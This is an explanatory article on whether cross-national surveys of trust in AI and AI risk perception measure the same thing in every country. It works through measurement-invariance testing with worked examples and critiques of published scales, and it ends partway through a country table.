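# Do cross-national measures of AI trust and risk perception mean the same thing everywhere?

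## What do global surveys say about trust in AI, and why might the scores not be comparable?

Cross-national surveys of opinion on artificial intelligence ask people in many countries the same questions and compare the answers. Universities, polling firms and research institutes run several of these surveys, some every year. The public usually sees the results as rankings or contrasts, such as that most Nigerians are willing to trust AI and most Finns are not, or that Americans are more pessimistic about it than people almost anywhere else. Researchers offer these contrasts to governments and companies to guide policy.

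Comparing these scores across countries means assuming that a score means the same thing in each one. A 5 on a seven-point trust scale should stand for the same amount of the same attitude in Lagos, Helsinki and Tokyo. If it doesn't, a gap between two countries could reflect a difference in trust, in how people understood the question, or in how they use the scale, and nobody can tell which from the averages alone. AI developers make a similar assumption when they pool ratings of AI outputs from people in different countries.

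### The headline findings

The broadest recent study of trust in AI comes from the University of Melbourne and the professional services firm KPMG. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people online in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with 1,001 to 1,098 respondents in each country. Each respondent read a description of one randomly chosen use of AI (generative AI, AI in healthcare, AI in hiring and promotion, or AI systems in general) and answered questions about it. A country's score for "trust in AI" is therefore an average across four different things. People were most willing to trust healthcare AI (52%) and least willing to trust AI in human resources (42%). Because the uses were assigned at random, the mix is about the same in every country and shouldn't distort comparisons between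 them.

The most widely reported finding is a split between emerging and advanced economies, as the International Monetary Fund classifies them. The shares of people who trusted AI, accepted it and considered it trustworthy were each 17 to 19 percentage points higher in emerging economies. Individual countries differed much more, with 79% of Nigerians willing to trust AI systems compared with 25% of Finns. Concern about risks was nearly the same in both groups of economies.

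| Measure | Example of the wording | Answers that count | All | Emerging | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | "How willing are you to trust AI" | Somewhat willing or more | 46% | 57% | 39% |
| Perceived trustworthiness | Most AI applications "are safe and secure to use" | Somewhat agree or more | 58% | 69% | 52% |
| Acceptance | "To what extent do you accept/approve the use of AI" | Moderately or more | 72% | 84% | 65% |
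| Perceived risk | "How concerned are you about these potential negative outcomes of AI" | To a moderate extent or more | 79% | 78% | 79% |
| Worry | To what extent do you feel worried | Moderately or more | 61% | 56% | 64% |

Gillespie and colleagues use these figures to suggest that the most enthusiastic emerging economies may be uniquely placed to gain a technological advantage through AI, and to describe the risks as a matter of universal concern. The figures support both claims only if the scores are comparable across countries. This applies to the claim about universal concern because finding no difference between countries also involves comparing them.

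An older survey found a similarly wide spread on a much simpler question. Rice and Wu (2025), in *Difference in and Influences on Public Opinion About Artificial Intelligence*, analysed telephone interviews that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, conducted with 32,330 adults in 20 economies from December 2019 to March 2020. Overall, 65.0% called AI good for society. The share ranged from 43.4% in France to 84.5% in India, and the top five economies were all in Asia. But the economy a person lived in explained only 5% to 7% of the variation in individual answers, so most of the disagreement was among people in the same economy.

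The polling company Ipsos repeats its questions every year. *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* reports that in the 2025 wave, an average of 52% of people across 30 countries were excited about products and services that use AI, while 53% said AI made them nervous, so some people must have said both. In the 2026 wave, which covered 32 countries, Americans were the most likely to expect AI to make their country's economy worse, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Ipsos places the United States with Canada, Australia and Great Britain in a group of English-speaking countries that are more nervous and less excited about AI.

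Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of data about AI, combines results from Ipsos, Pew, the Melbourne study and others to describe opinion in more than 30 countries. It concludes that Southeast Asian countries are consistently the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it, while North Americans and Europeans are more sceptical.

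### Different questions under one name

Survey researchers call the thing they want to measure a construct. Trust in AI is a construct that nobody observes directly, so researchers infer it from what people say or do. An item is a single question or statement that respondents answer. Much of the confusion in this field comes from treating two constructs as one because both are called "trust" or "attitudes to AI".

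The Pew question measures an attitude in the broad sense, meaning a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of something. Interviewers told people to consider all the advantages and disadvantages of AI and then asked whether it had mostly been a good or a bad thing for society. A person can answer "good" without being willing to rely on any AI system.

Gillespie and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system, for example by relying on its output or giving it personal data, because one expects it to work well. Perceived trustworthiness is the belief that AI systems are accurate, safe and ethically sound, without requiring a willingness to be vulnerable. The two are strongly correlated (.79 in the Melbourne data), but people rated AI systems higher on trustworthiness than on trust. Gillespie and colleagues' explanation is that judging a system reliable doesn't expose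 a person to any risk.

Perceived risk in principle combines a person's sense of how likely a harm is with their sense of how bad it would be. Respondents to the Melbourne survey rated how concerned they were about 13 possible outcomes, from cyberattacks to job loss, but did not rate likelihood and severity separately. Someone who thinks a disaster is improbable could therefore give the same answer as someone who thinks a nuisance is certain.

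Other surveys measure trust in different parties. Morning Consult's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) measures whether people trust particular AI brands to do the right thing, which is a judgement about companies. A person who thinks a chatbot's answers are accurate but its maker is unscrupulous would score high on several Melbourne items and low on this one. The AI Index includes data on whether people trust their own government to regulate AI.

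Whether the Japanese appear positive about AI depends on the survey question. In the Pew survey, 77.9% of Japanese respondents called AI good for society, compared with 43.4% of French respondents. In the Melbourne survey, the two countries have the same average trust score, 3.5 out of 7. Some of the discrepancy could reflect real change, since almost five years and the release of ChatGPT separate the surveys, or a difference in method, since Pew used telephones and the Melbourne team used the web. Japanese willingness to rely on AI did fall sharply between the Melbourne team's 2022 and 2024 surveys, from 4.0 to 3.3, but the 2022 score was already about level with the French score of 3.9. A likelier explanation for much of the discrepancy is that approving of AI's effect on society is different from being willing to depend on it, and that the Japanese and French publics combine these attitudes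 differently.

Answer options can affect survey results as much as question wording does. According to the AI Index, majorities in most countries say that AI's benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Gillespie and colleagues found that only 42% of respondents thought the benefits outweighed the risks, with majorities in just eight of 47 countries. But their respondents could also say that benefits and risks were balanced, and 26% did, while 32% thought the risks were greater. Among those who chose one side or the other, 57% thought the benefits were greater and 43% the risks.

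Scores also depend on how answers are grouped. The 72% who accept AI include everyone who accepts it "moderately"; only a third accept it highly or completely. Gillespie and colleagues report that 35% of people are unwilling to trust AI and another 19% are ambivalent. *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*, the University of Melbourne's press release for the study, combines the two groups and describes more than half of people as "unwilling to trust AI".

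### One item or several

The Pew question is a single item. The Melbourne team used multi-item scales, which average the answers to several items into a score. It measured trust with seven items and trustworthiness with nine.

An answer to a survey question reflects the attitude being measured, but also other things, such as a misread word, a recent news story or a quirk of that question. Averaging several questions reduces the errors that are independent of one another. If the errors on seven questions are independent and have equal variance, the error in their average has one seventh of the variance of the error on a single question. But averaging can't remove an error that all seven questions share. If something about the survey raises every answer in one country by half a point, the average also rises by half a point.

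The more important advantage of a scale is that researchers can check the items against each other. If Indians and Germans give similar answers on six trust items but differ widely on the seventh, there is reason to suspect the seventh. With a single item, researchers cannot make this check, so they cannot tell a peculiarity of the question from a difference in opinion. Rice and Wu acknowledge that the Pew questions are not the standard multi-item scales of earlier research. The poll still has some value because anyone can read the question and see what people answered, which a composite score does not offer. But comparing economies requires assuming that the question works the same way in each, and the data cannot test that assumption.

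The Pew figures are also harder to compare because Rice and Wu dropped the 14.2% of respondents who volunteered "both" or "neither", did not know, or refused. If 60% of people in one country said good, 30% said bad and 10% said both, while in another 40% said good, 20% said bad and 40% said both, each country would score 67% after the exclusion. The two would rank equally despite their quite different opinions.

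### Three ways a comparison can fail

Researchers who study cross-cultural measurement divide these problems into construct bias, method bias and item bias, which distort comparisons in different ways.

Construct bias occurs when the concept being measured differs between groups, so the same survey items do not capture the same attitude. For instance, people in one country might take "trusting AI" to mean believing that the software works, while people in another take it to mean believing that the state and the companies behind it will act responsibly. No correction could make the two countries' scores comparable, because they measure different things.

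Method bias comes from how researchers ask questions or how people answer them, and it tends to affect many items at once. If people in one country habitually choose the upper end of a seven-point scale, their country will look more trusting of AI than one whose people have the same opinions but prefer the middle. Differences in who is sampled can also cause method bias. In the Melbourne sample, 87% of the Indian respondents had a university degree, compared with 31% of the Germans, and Gillespie and colleagues note that online panels in emerging economies tend to overrepresent educated, urban, younger and richer people. The differences between countries held when they controlled for age and education. This is somewhat reassuring, but statistical controls can't make up for the missing opinions of people who never join online panels.

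Item bias occurs when one question works differently in one group while the rest of the scale is fine. One Melbourne trust item measures willingness to share information about oneself with an AI system, and people in a country with strict habits of privacy might score low on it even if they trust AI as much as anyone else. Because the scale has seven items, one such question changes the country's average only a little, and researchers can find it and deal with it. A bias that affects the whole questionnaire is harder to detect because it looks just like a real difference in trust.

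Trust in AI was 18 percentage points higher in emerging economies than in advanced ones. A habit of giving higher answers to everything doesn't explain the gap well, because it would also raise reported concern about risks, and people in emerging economies reported no more concern and rather less worry. But such a habit could still account for part of the gap. If it added, hypothetically, ten points to every percentage in the emerging economies, the real gap in trust would be 8 points, and concern about risks, which looked similar in both groups, would really be 11 points lower in the emerging economies. The published averages are compatible with an effect of this size and with no effect at all.

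Gillespie and colleagues took several steps to make their results comparable. Professional translators put the questionnaire into each language, and different translators put it back into English as a check. The team removed inattentive respondents. They also report that every scale was reliable, with values of Cronbach's alpha, an index of how closely the items in a scale move together, between .81 and .96. These precautions are sensible, but they don't establish that scores are comparable across countries. Back-translation can catch a wrong word, but it can't show that "somewhat willing" marks the same degree of willingness in Korean and in Spanish. A reliable scale can still give scores that are too high in one country, just as a consistent bathroom scale can read three kilos heavy. Detecting such differences requires a test of measurement invariance, the property that people with the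 same level of a construct give the same expected answers whichever group they belong to. Gillespie and colleagues report no such test across their 47 countries.

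## How does a test of measurement invariance work?

A test of measurement invariance starts with a model of how a person answers a question. Researchers fit the model to the answers from every country at once, require some of its parameters to be the same in every country, and check whether it still fits the data. If it doesn't, at least one question probably works differently in at least one country.

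### The factor model

For person i, item j and country g, the model is:

x(ijg) = intercept(jg) + loading(jg) × construct(ig) + error(ijg)

Here x is the person's answer and the construct is their attitude, such as trust in AI. The loading is how much the expected answer rises when the construct rises by one unit. The intercept is the expected answer when the construct is zero. The error includes everything else that affects the answer, and it averages zero.

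Suppose an item has an intercept of 5 and a loading of 2. Someone whose attitude is one unit above zero should answer 7 on average. If another country's translation is more strongly worded, so that people hesitate to agree, the intercept there might be 4, and a person with the same attitude would answer 6 on average.

Because the construct itself is hidden, researchers work with averages and covariances of the answers. Averaging the model over everyone in a country gives:

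mean of item j in country g = intercept(jg) + loading(jg) × mean of the construct in country g

Within a country, the covariance between two items is the product of their loadings times the variance of the construct, provided their errors are unrelated. Items with high loadings therefore move together strongly, which lets researchers estimate the loadings from data. *Measurement invariance in the social sciences* (Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues, 2023) gives the same equations in matrix form and describes multigroup confirmatory factor analysis as the most popular way to use them. In this procedure, software searches for the intercepts, loadings and variances that bring the model's means and covariances as close as possible to the observed ones in all the countries together.

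### Four levels of invariance

Researchers usually fit a sequence of models, each stricter than the one before.

| Level | What must be the same in every country | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which construct | No numbers yet |
| Metric | Also the loadings | Associations with other variables |
| Scalar | Also the intercepts | Means |
| Strict | Also the error variances | Also the spread of raw scores |

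Configural invariance fails when the items group differently across countries, for instance when the answers to a trust scale split into two clusters in one country. Construct bias can show up this way.

Metric invariance gives the construct a common unit. Zercher, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, explain that a one-unit increase then has the same meaning in each group, so researchers can compare covariances and unstandardised regression coefficients. For instance, they could ask whether trust in AI falls faster with age in Japan than in France. Differences in intercepts don't matter for this question, because adding a constant to everyone's answers doesn't change covariances. But the comparison also assumes that age is unrelated to the items' errors, which the usual test doesn't check.

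Ranking countries requires scalar invariance, which means that loadings and intercepts are equal across countries. The intercepts then cancel when one subtracts an item's mean in country A from its mean in country B, leaving the loading times the difference in average attitude. If the intercepts are unequal, the result also includes their difference.

Strict invariance also requires equal error variances across groups. Errors average zero, so their variance doesn't affect a comparison of means, and researchers rarely test this level.

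### An example with one odd item

Suppose the publics of countries A and B have the same average attitude to AI. Both answer four items, each scored from 1 to 10, and every loading is 1. Three of the items have the same intercept in both countries and average 5. The fourth item's intercept is 1.5 points higher in B, perhaps because the translator chose milder wording, so that item averages 5 in A and 6.5 in B.

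The four-item average is 5 in A and 5.375 in B, because the 1.5-point gap on the fourth question is averaged over four questions. If scores have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, the resulting gap of 0.375 points is 0.17 standard deviations, although the two publics don't differ in attitude at all. A standard deviation of 2.2 is realistic for a scale like this. *Measurement invariance of the artificial intelligence attitude scale* (Talik, Talik and Grassini, 2025) reports item statistics for Poland that imply about that value for the AIAS-4, a four-item scale of general attitudes towards AI. With 1,000 respondents in each country, the false gap would be nearly four standard errors, so it would easily be statistically significant. A survey with only the fourth question would show a gap of 1.5 points.

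Configural and metric models would fit these data well, because a shift in an intercept doesn't change how the items vary together. The scalar model would not fit well, because it holds the intercepts equal. It can then explain differences between the countries only by a difference in average attitude, which would move all four items by the same amount. The closest it could come is a gap of 0.375 on every item, while the observed gaps are 0, 0, 0 and 1.5.

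### Counting degrees of freedom

The degrees of freedom of a model are the number of observed means, variances and covariances minus the number of values the software estimates freely. A model with zero degrees of freedom can match any data perfectly, so its fit is not a test of the model.

A four-item scale gives researchers 14 statistics per country (four means, four variances and six covariances). An attitude has no natural zero or unit, so in the configural model they set the construct's mean to 0 and its variance to 1 in every country. The software then estimates 12 parameters per country (four intercepts, four loadings and four error variances), which leaves two degrees of freedom, compared with none for a three-item scale.

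The metric model constrains the four loadings in each additional country to equal those in the first. Equal loadings put the countries on a common unit, so the variance of the construct can now differ between them. Constraining four loadings and freeing one variance gives a net gain of three degrees of freedom per additional country. Klopp and Klößner state the rule in *Scaling Metric Measurement Invariance Models*: "Apply the scaling restriction in one group only!" The scalar model also constrains the four intercepts and frees the mean of the construct, again for a net gain of three. The strict model constrains the four error variances as well and frees no further parameters.

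| Model | 4 items, 2 countries | 4 items, 3 countries | 7 items, 47 countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Configural | 4 | 6 | 658 |
| Metric | 7 | 12 | 934 |
| Scalar | 10 | 18 | 1,210 |
| Strict | 14 | 26 | 1,532 |

The last column shows what testing the Melbourne trust scale would involve if its seven items formed a single factor. Going from metric to scalar invariance would add 276 restrictions, and it would be surprising if all of them held exactly.

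At the scalar step, researchers can easily forget to let the construct's mean differ between countries. Mplus' *Testing for Measurement Invariance*, a guide to a widely used statistics program, specifies that the scalar model fixes this mean at zero in one group and leaves it free in the others. If a researcher fixes it at zero in every group, equal intercepts and loadings force each item's mean to be the same in every country. Suppose the public in country B really is one point more favourable to AI and all four items reflect this accurately. The model will fit badly because it requires the countries to have the same average attitude, and the researcher will wrongly conclude that the scale is faulty.

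Readers can often tell that a scalar model wrongly held average attitudes equal across countries by counting its degrees of freedom. Talik and colleagues compared Poland, the United Kingdom and the United States. They let the errors of two items correlate in each country, which removes one degree of freedom per country, so their configural model should have 3 degrees of freedom and their metric model 9. They report both of these numbers, and also the expected 7 for a version of the metric model with one item's loading free. Their scalar model should have 15 with all loadings equal, or 13 with that loading still free, but they report 17. The most likely explanation is that the model also held the average attitude equal in all three countries. If so, some of its misfit could come from real differences of opinion.

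Errors of this kind are common. Schroeders and Gnambs (2020), in *Degrees of Freedom in Multigroup Confirmatory Factor Analyses*, recalculated the degrees of freedom for 302 invariance tests in 128 studies from leading psychological assessment journals. About a quarter of the articles had at least one discrepancy, and discrepancies were more common at the metric and scalar steps.

A single question, such as Pew's, can't be tested this way because one item provides only a mean and a variance, fewer numbers than the model has to estimate. *A penalized heteroskedastic ordered probit model for DIF (measurement invariance) testing* (2026) proposes an invariance test for single-item measures, but any such test needs added assumptions to distinguish a general shift in how people answer from a shift in attitude.

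### How bad a fit counts as failure

The basic measure of misfit is the chi-square statistic, which grows with the gap between the model's means and covariances and the observed ones. It also grows with the number of respondents. In a survey of 48,000 people, differences far too small to matter will produce a significant chi-square, so most researchers rely on two indices that adjust for this.

RMSEA, the root mean square error of approximation, is the misfit per degree of freedom and per respondent. With N respondents in total:

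RMSEA = √[(chi-square − df) / (df × (N − 1))]

CFI, the comparative fit index, compares the model with a baseline model in which the items are unrelated to each other:

CFI = 1 − (model chi-square − model df) / (baseline chi-square − baseline df)

When chi-square is smaller than its degrees of freedom, researchers count the difference as zero. A CFI of 1 and an RMSEA of 0 are the best possible values. *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness* (Yang and Ma, 2026) uses fairly typical standards for a single model: a CFI of at least .90, or .95 under a stricter standard, and an RMSEA of at most .08.

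Researchers judge invariance by how much the fit worsens from one level to the next. Suppose that 1,001 people in two countries answer four items, and the baseline model has a chi-square of 3,012 with 12 degrees of freedom. The metric model has a chi-square of 17 with 7 degrees of freedom, and the scalar model has 80 with 10. From the metric to the scalar model, CFI drops from .997 to .977 and RMSEA rises from .038 to .084.

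This scale fails by the usual standards. The most common rule is that CFI should not drop by more than about .01, which comes from a simulation by Cheung and Rensvold, *Evaluating goodness-of-fit indexes for testing measurement invariance* (2002). They examined 20 fit indices with two groups and recommended the change in CFI as one of three that did not depend on sample size or model complexity. Chen (2007) suggested combining this rule with a limit of .015 on the rise in RMSEA.

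Simulations of two groups are weak evidence for how to judge surveys of 30 or 50 countries. Rutkowski and Svetina (2014) studied larger numbers of groups and proposed looser limits for the metric step, a drop of .020 in CFI and a rise of .030 in RMSEA. For the scalar step, they kept the limit at .010 for both indices. Their looser limits therefore make it easier to justify comparing associations, but not ranking countries. Meade, Johnson and Braddy argued for a much stricter rule in *Power and sensitivity of alternative fit indices in tests of measurement invariance*. They simulated data known to be non-invariant and found that a CFI change of .002 generally worked well as a cut-off. A CFI drop of .006 would exceed that cut-off but fall within Rutkowski and Svetina's limits for both steps.

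In a comparison of two equally large samples on a four-item scale with the spread and correlations of the AIAS-4, CFI drops by about .01, the rule's threshold, when one item's intercept shifts by roughly half a point in one country. This biases that country's four-item average by about 0.12 points, or 0.06 standard deviations, which is small. But CFI pools the misfit over the whole sample, so with 20 equally large countries, one item in one country has to shift by more than a full point to produce the same drop. A scale can therefore pass overall while one country's score is noticeably wrong, and a researcher who cares about a particular country should look at its items separately.

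### Partial invariance and factor alignment

When a scale fails the scalar test, researchers can let the intercepts of the items that caused the failure differ between countries and keep the rest equal, which is called partial invariance. In the example, they would let the fourth item's intercept differ in country B. The other three items show no gap, so the model now correctly estimates no difference in average attitude.

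The correction works because the three unchanged items were the sound ones, but a researcher cannot tell this from the data alone. Suppose instead that B's public is 1.5 points more favourable to AI, that the fourth item reflects this accurately, and that poor translations of the other three each lower answers by 1.5 points. The observed averages would still be 5, 5, 5 and 6.5. A researcher who trusted the majority of items would again find no difference, but would now be wrong. Wallin and Huang (2026), in *Differential Item Functioning*, give a similar example with five items, the last two shifted by 0.6 and 0.8. If a researcher treats the fifth item as sound, the estimated group mean rises by 0.8 and the three sound items appear biased in the opposite direction, but the model's predictions stay the same.

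Choosing which items to free also becomes laborious with dozens of countries. Factor alignment (unrelated to AI alignment) automates the job. According to *Deep Neural Networks for Detecting Statistical Model Misspecifications* (2021), the method starts from the configural model, in which every country has its own loadings and intercepts. It then chooses each country's mean and variance to minimize a penalty on differences in loadings and intercepts between countries.

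The penalty grows roughly with the square root of each difference, so a solution with one large difference usually has a lower penalty than one with several moderate differences. In the example, setting the attitude gap to 0 leaves one intercept difference of 1.5, with a penalty of about 1.2. Setting it to 0.375 leaves three differences of 0.375 and one of 1.125, with a total penalty of about 2.9. Alignment therefore sets the gap to 0. Like partial invariance, it assumes that most items work alike in most countries. Because alignment only re-expresses the configural model, the two fit the data equally well, so good fit can't confirm this assumption.

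Yang and Ma, for example, reanalysed a survey of 69,534 people in 68 countries and regions. The survey measured the perceived trustworthiness of scientists with 12 items and four factors. Configural and metric invariance held, but scalar and strict invariance did not. The software could not find a solution for the partial model, and alignment produced usable results for only two of the four factors.

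Yang and Ma found that 62 of the 68 countries changed position between the original ranking and the aligned one, by a median of three places and at most 15. Most of this change came from dropping two factors rather than from alignment. When they compared aligned and unaligned scores for the two remaining factors, 36 countries moved, the median change was one place, and the rank correlation was .995, though one country still moved 11 places.

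### Item response methods

The factor model treats an answer as a number on a continuous scale. Item response theory, which comes largely from educational testing, models the probability of each answer instead. For a yes-or-no question with discrimination a and intercept d, the log odds of "yes" from a person with attitude θ are aθ + d. The discrimination corresponds to the loading in the factor model. In item response theory, an item shows differential item functioning if people with the same θ but from different groups have different chances of giving a particular answer.

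For ordered answers, an item response model has a separate threshold for each step up the scale. This suits attitude questions, because a translation might shift the meaning of only one answer option. In a factor model, that shift would appear only as a change in the item's average and covariances, but an item response model can identify the step at which the two languages diverge.

To put groups on a common scale, researchers traditionally rely on anchor items, which they assume work the same way in every group. Ouyang, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accounting for Measurement Bias* that this assumption is hard to justify when comparing many countries. Researchers don't know in advance which items work the same way in every country, there may be none, and no country is the obvious reference for the others. Their method instead assumes that most combinations of item and country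 are free of bias. They applied it to data from 277,138 students in 37 countries in the 2022 round of PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds.

PISA fits one model to all countries, flags the combinations of item and country that deviate by more than a threshold, and gives these their own values. Ouyang and colleagues note that the threshold fell from 0.3 in 2015 to 0.12 in 2022, and that the technical reports don't clearly explain why. Their simulations also show that the initial model can hide some biases, so the procedure never flags them.

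### Composite scores and MICOM

Some studies of technology acceptance treat a score as a composite, a weighted sum of the items, instead of using a factor model. They estimate the weights by partial least squares. The corresponding invariance procedure is MICOM (measurement invariance of composite models). *Assessing the Measurement Invariance of the Human–Computer Trust Scale* (2025) applies its three steps to five countries, two at a time.

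The first step, configural invariance, requires the same items, data treatment and software settings in each country. Researchers can establish it by design, without a statistical test. The second step, compositional invariance, requires that the composite computed with one country's weights correlate almost perfectly with the composite computed with the other's. Researchers set the threshold by shuffling respondents between the countries many times and seeing how low the correlation falls by chance. In the last step, they test whether the composites have equal means and variances.

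Despite the similar names, these steps do not match the levels of the factor approach, and MICOM never tests intercepts. In the example with one odd item, the weights would be the same in both countries, so the scale would pass the test of compositional invariance. The last step would then show the false gap of 0.375 points as a difference in means, without indicating that a single item caused it. Passing the first two steps can support comparing associations, but it does not protect a ranking from this kind of error.

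### The shift that no test can see

All of these procedures compare items with one another, and this leaves a blind spot. Suppose that something about country B raises every intercept in proportion to the item's loading, by c times the loading. The mean of each item in B is then:

intercept + c × loading + loading × average attitude = intercept + loading × (average attitude + c)

The right-hand side is exactly what the scalar model predicts for a country with no bias and an average attitude that is higher by c. The model therefore assigns the whole shift to the construct's mean. It fits perfectly and the scale passes the test, even though the estimated average attitude in B is too high by c.

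For instance, if the four loadings are 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6 and c is 0.5, answers in B rise by 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 points for reasons unrelated to attitude. A researcher would find scalar invariance and report that the public in B is half a unit more favourable to AI, even if the two publics hold the same attitudes.

Item response methods have the same problem. Wallin and Huang derive the same result for yes-or-no items, and *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (2026) extends it to ordered answers. In both cases, the data cannot separate a shift of this kind from a difference in the construct unless some items are known to be sound.

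When the loadings are nearly equal, a shift that is the same for every item is nearly proportional to them. If the loadings are 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1 and every answer in B rises by half a point, the scalar model estimates an attitude gap of about 0.5 and misses each item's mean by no more than about 0.05 points. An ordinary survey would not detect so small a misfit. Short attitude scales often have loadings this similar. On the Polish version of the AIAS-4, they run from .86 to .91. A national habit of giving higher answers is therefore among the hardest problems to find with an invariance test, even though it would distort a ranking the most.

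The test of equal loadings also misses differences that change every loading by the same proportion. If people in B spread their answers more widely for the same differences in attitude, so that every loading is 20% higher, the metric model attributes this to a wider range of attitudes in B. The scale passes, and the estimated covariance between attitude and age in B is 20% too large.

Items with reversed wording can expose some of these shifts. Agreement with "AI will harm society" indicates a less favourable attitude, so the item has a negative loading. A more favourable attitude would raise agreement with positive items and lower agreement with this one, whereas a habit of agreeing with everything would raise both. The scalar model can't explain both increases by a difference in attitude. All four AIAS-4 items are worded in favour of AI, so the scale lacks this safeguard. Even reversed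 items would not reveal a wish to appear modern, because it would change answers in the same directions as a more favourable attitude.

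## Do scales of general attitudes toward AI pass the test?

Researchers have tested only a few scales of attitudes toward AI for invariance across countries. Three recent tests covered a general attitude scale in three countries, a scale of support for military AI in nine, and a scale of confidence in learning to use AI in 12. Loadings were equal or nearly equal in all three tests, so researchers can compare associations across countries with some confidence. However, intercepts clearly differed on the general attitude scale, and whether they count as equal on the other two depends on the model and the cut-off.

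### A failure that comes mostly from one item

The AIAS-4 asks people to rate four statements from 1 to 10: that AI will improve their life, that it will improve their work, that they will use it in the future, and that it is positive for humanity. Talik and colleagues translated the scale into Polish and compared 511 Polish respondents with 230 British and 300 American ones. The British and American answers came from Grassini's *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)* (2023), which introduced the scale.

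The configural model fitted almost perfectly, with a CFI of 1.000, so the four items form a single factor in each country. Requiring equal loadings lowered CFI only to .997, but RMSEA rose from 0 to .031, more than the .015 increase Talik and colleagues allowed. When they let the loading of item 4 (on humanity) differ between countries, the fit recovered. Requiring equal intercepts then lowered CFI to .975 and raised RMSEA to .067. They concluded that researchers should avoid using the scale to compare average attitudes across these countries.

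Talik and colleagues focus on item 4, which concerns AI's value for humanity, while the other three items concern a person's own life, work and plans. They suggest that item 4 may measure a separate attitude, which culture shapes, and advise researchers to drop or rewrite it in cross-cultural work. A simpler possible explanation is the Polish wording, which translates as "positive for humanity/brings benefits to humanity", so Polish respondents saw a second phrasing that English speakers did not.

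The item averages suggest that a different item caused most of the trouble with intercepts. (The last column uses unrounded averages.)

| Item | Poland | UK | US | US minus Poland |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI will improve my life | 5.35 | 5.06 | 5.80 | 0.45 |
| 2. AI will improve my work | 4.98 | 5.09 | 5.53 | 0.55 |
| 3. I will use AI in the future | 5.83 | 6.19 | 7.14 | 1.31 |
| 4. AI is positive for humanity | 5.66 | 5.57 | 6.17 | 0.51 |
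| Average of all four | 5.46 | 5.48 | 6.16 | 0.71 |
| Average without item 3 | 5.33 | 5.24 | 5.83 | 0.50 |
| Average without item 4 | 5.39 | 5.45 | 6.16 | 0.77 |

Americans scored about half a point above Poles on three of the items, but 1.31 points above them on future use (item 3). The extra 0.8 points is around seven standard errors, far too large to be chance. Dropping item 3 cuts the average gap from 0.71 to 0.50. It also moves Poland from just behind the UK to ahead of it, although the difference is too small to mean much either way. Dropping item 4 instead would widen the American lead over Poland.

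The scalar model probably also held average attitudes equal, judging by its degrees of freedom, so real differences in attitude may have added to its misfit. But they can't explain most of it. According to the fit table, going from the metric to the scalar model added 77 points of chi-square. (Talik and colleagues report a difference of 71.4, which matches no pair of models in that table.) The countries' average scores differ by at most about a third of a standard deviation, which in samples of this size would produce only about 20 of those points. Without them, CFI would still drop by roughly .016, so the scale would probably fail a correct test too, though less badly. Item 3 accounts for most of the remaining misfit. If its intercept were allowed to differ between countries, the scale would probably pass. Americans would still come out more favourable to AI than Poles, by about half a point.

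Item 3 may also reflect differences between the samples more than between the countries. Grassini recruited people through Prolific, an online research platform, and about 60% of them had a university degree. Before answering, they read an overview of AI that mentioned streaming recommendations, grammar checkers and chatbots. Someone who has just learned that streaming recommendations count as AI has good reason to say they will use it. The Polish respondents were recruited through a polling company. They were about seven years older on average, and 27% had higher education. Talik and colleagues do not mention giving them a similar overview. The study therefore compares members of a research platform with a much broader sample of Polish adults, and no invariance test can separate that difference from a difference in nationality.

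The same scale can fail within one country and language, so a failure between countries doesn't have to come from translation. *Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence and Gender Differences Among Spanish Emerging Adults* (Gomez-Baya, Rodriguez-Sanchez and Garcia-Moro, 2026) compared women's and men's answers to the AIAS-4 among 407 university students in Andalusia. Loadings were equal for the two groups, but intercepts were not. Men answered all four items more favourably, with the largest gap on whether AI will improve their lives. The paper suggests that measurement bias may explain women's greater scepticism.

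### One score for several patterns of opinion

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) studied support for military AI using a January 2026 Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in each of nine countries. Respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how appropriate six military uses of AI are. Three are non-lethal, such as analysing satellite images to find enemy supply routes. The other three involve lethal force, and the most extreme is a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention.

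When Jungherr and colleagues treated all six answers as signs of a single attitude, requiring equal loadings across countries lowered CFI by only .002. Requiring equal intercepts lowered it by another .015, so the scale failed the scalar test. When they treated support for non-lethal and lethal uses as two attitudes, requiring equal intercepts lowered CFI by .009, just inside the usual limit of .010. They call this approximate invariance and advise readers to treat the country averages as approximate too.

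France and Italy show the problem with a single score. Their overall scores are nearly identical (4.97 and 5.00), but the French were more approving than the Italians of AI that analyses satellite images (5.39 against 5.19) and less approving of the autonomous system that kills (4.42 against 4.65). A single difference in attitude could not produce gaps in opposite directions. Similarly, British respondents rated the lethal uses 0.57 points below the non-lethal ones on average, while Chinese respondents rated them only 0.23 points lower.

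This can happen even if everyone understands the questions, because the British may object more strongly to machines that kill. Across the whole sample, the factors for the two attitudes correlate at .96, so researchers lose little information by using one score to study why some individuals are more supportive than others. They lose more when they use it to rank countries, because country averages differ little. Only about 5% of the variation in support is between countries, and the country averages have a standard deviation of about 0.28 points, so a bias of 0.2 points in a few of them could change the ranking.

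The table gives each country's average support, the share of missing answers to the six items, and Cronbach's alpha for three of the survey's scales.

| Country | Support for military AI | Missing answers | Alpha: military AI | Alpha: AI benefits | Alpha: AI risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.39 | 9% | .82 | .71 | .73 |
| Taiwan | 5.30 | 9% | .90 | .80 | .71 |
| Spain | 5.15 | 19% | .90 | .86 | .78 |
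| Italy | 5.00 | 23% | .92 | .86 | .81 |
| France | 4.97 | 30% | .90 | .85 | .82 |
| US | 4.88 | 21% | .90 | .88 | .81 |
| Germany | 4.83 | 23% | .90 | .84 | .74 |
| Finland | 4.79 | 14% | .91 | .87 | .78 |
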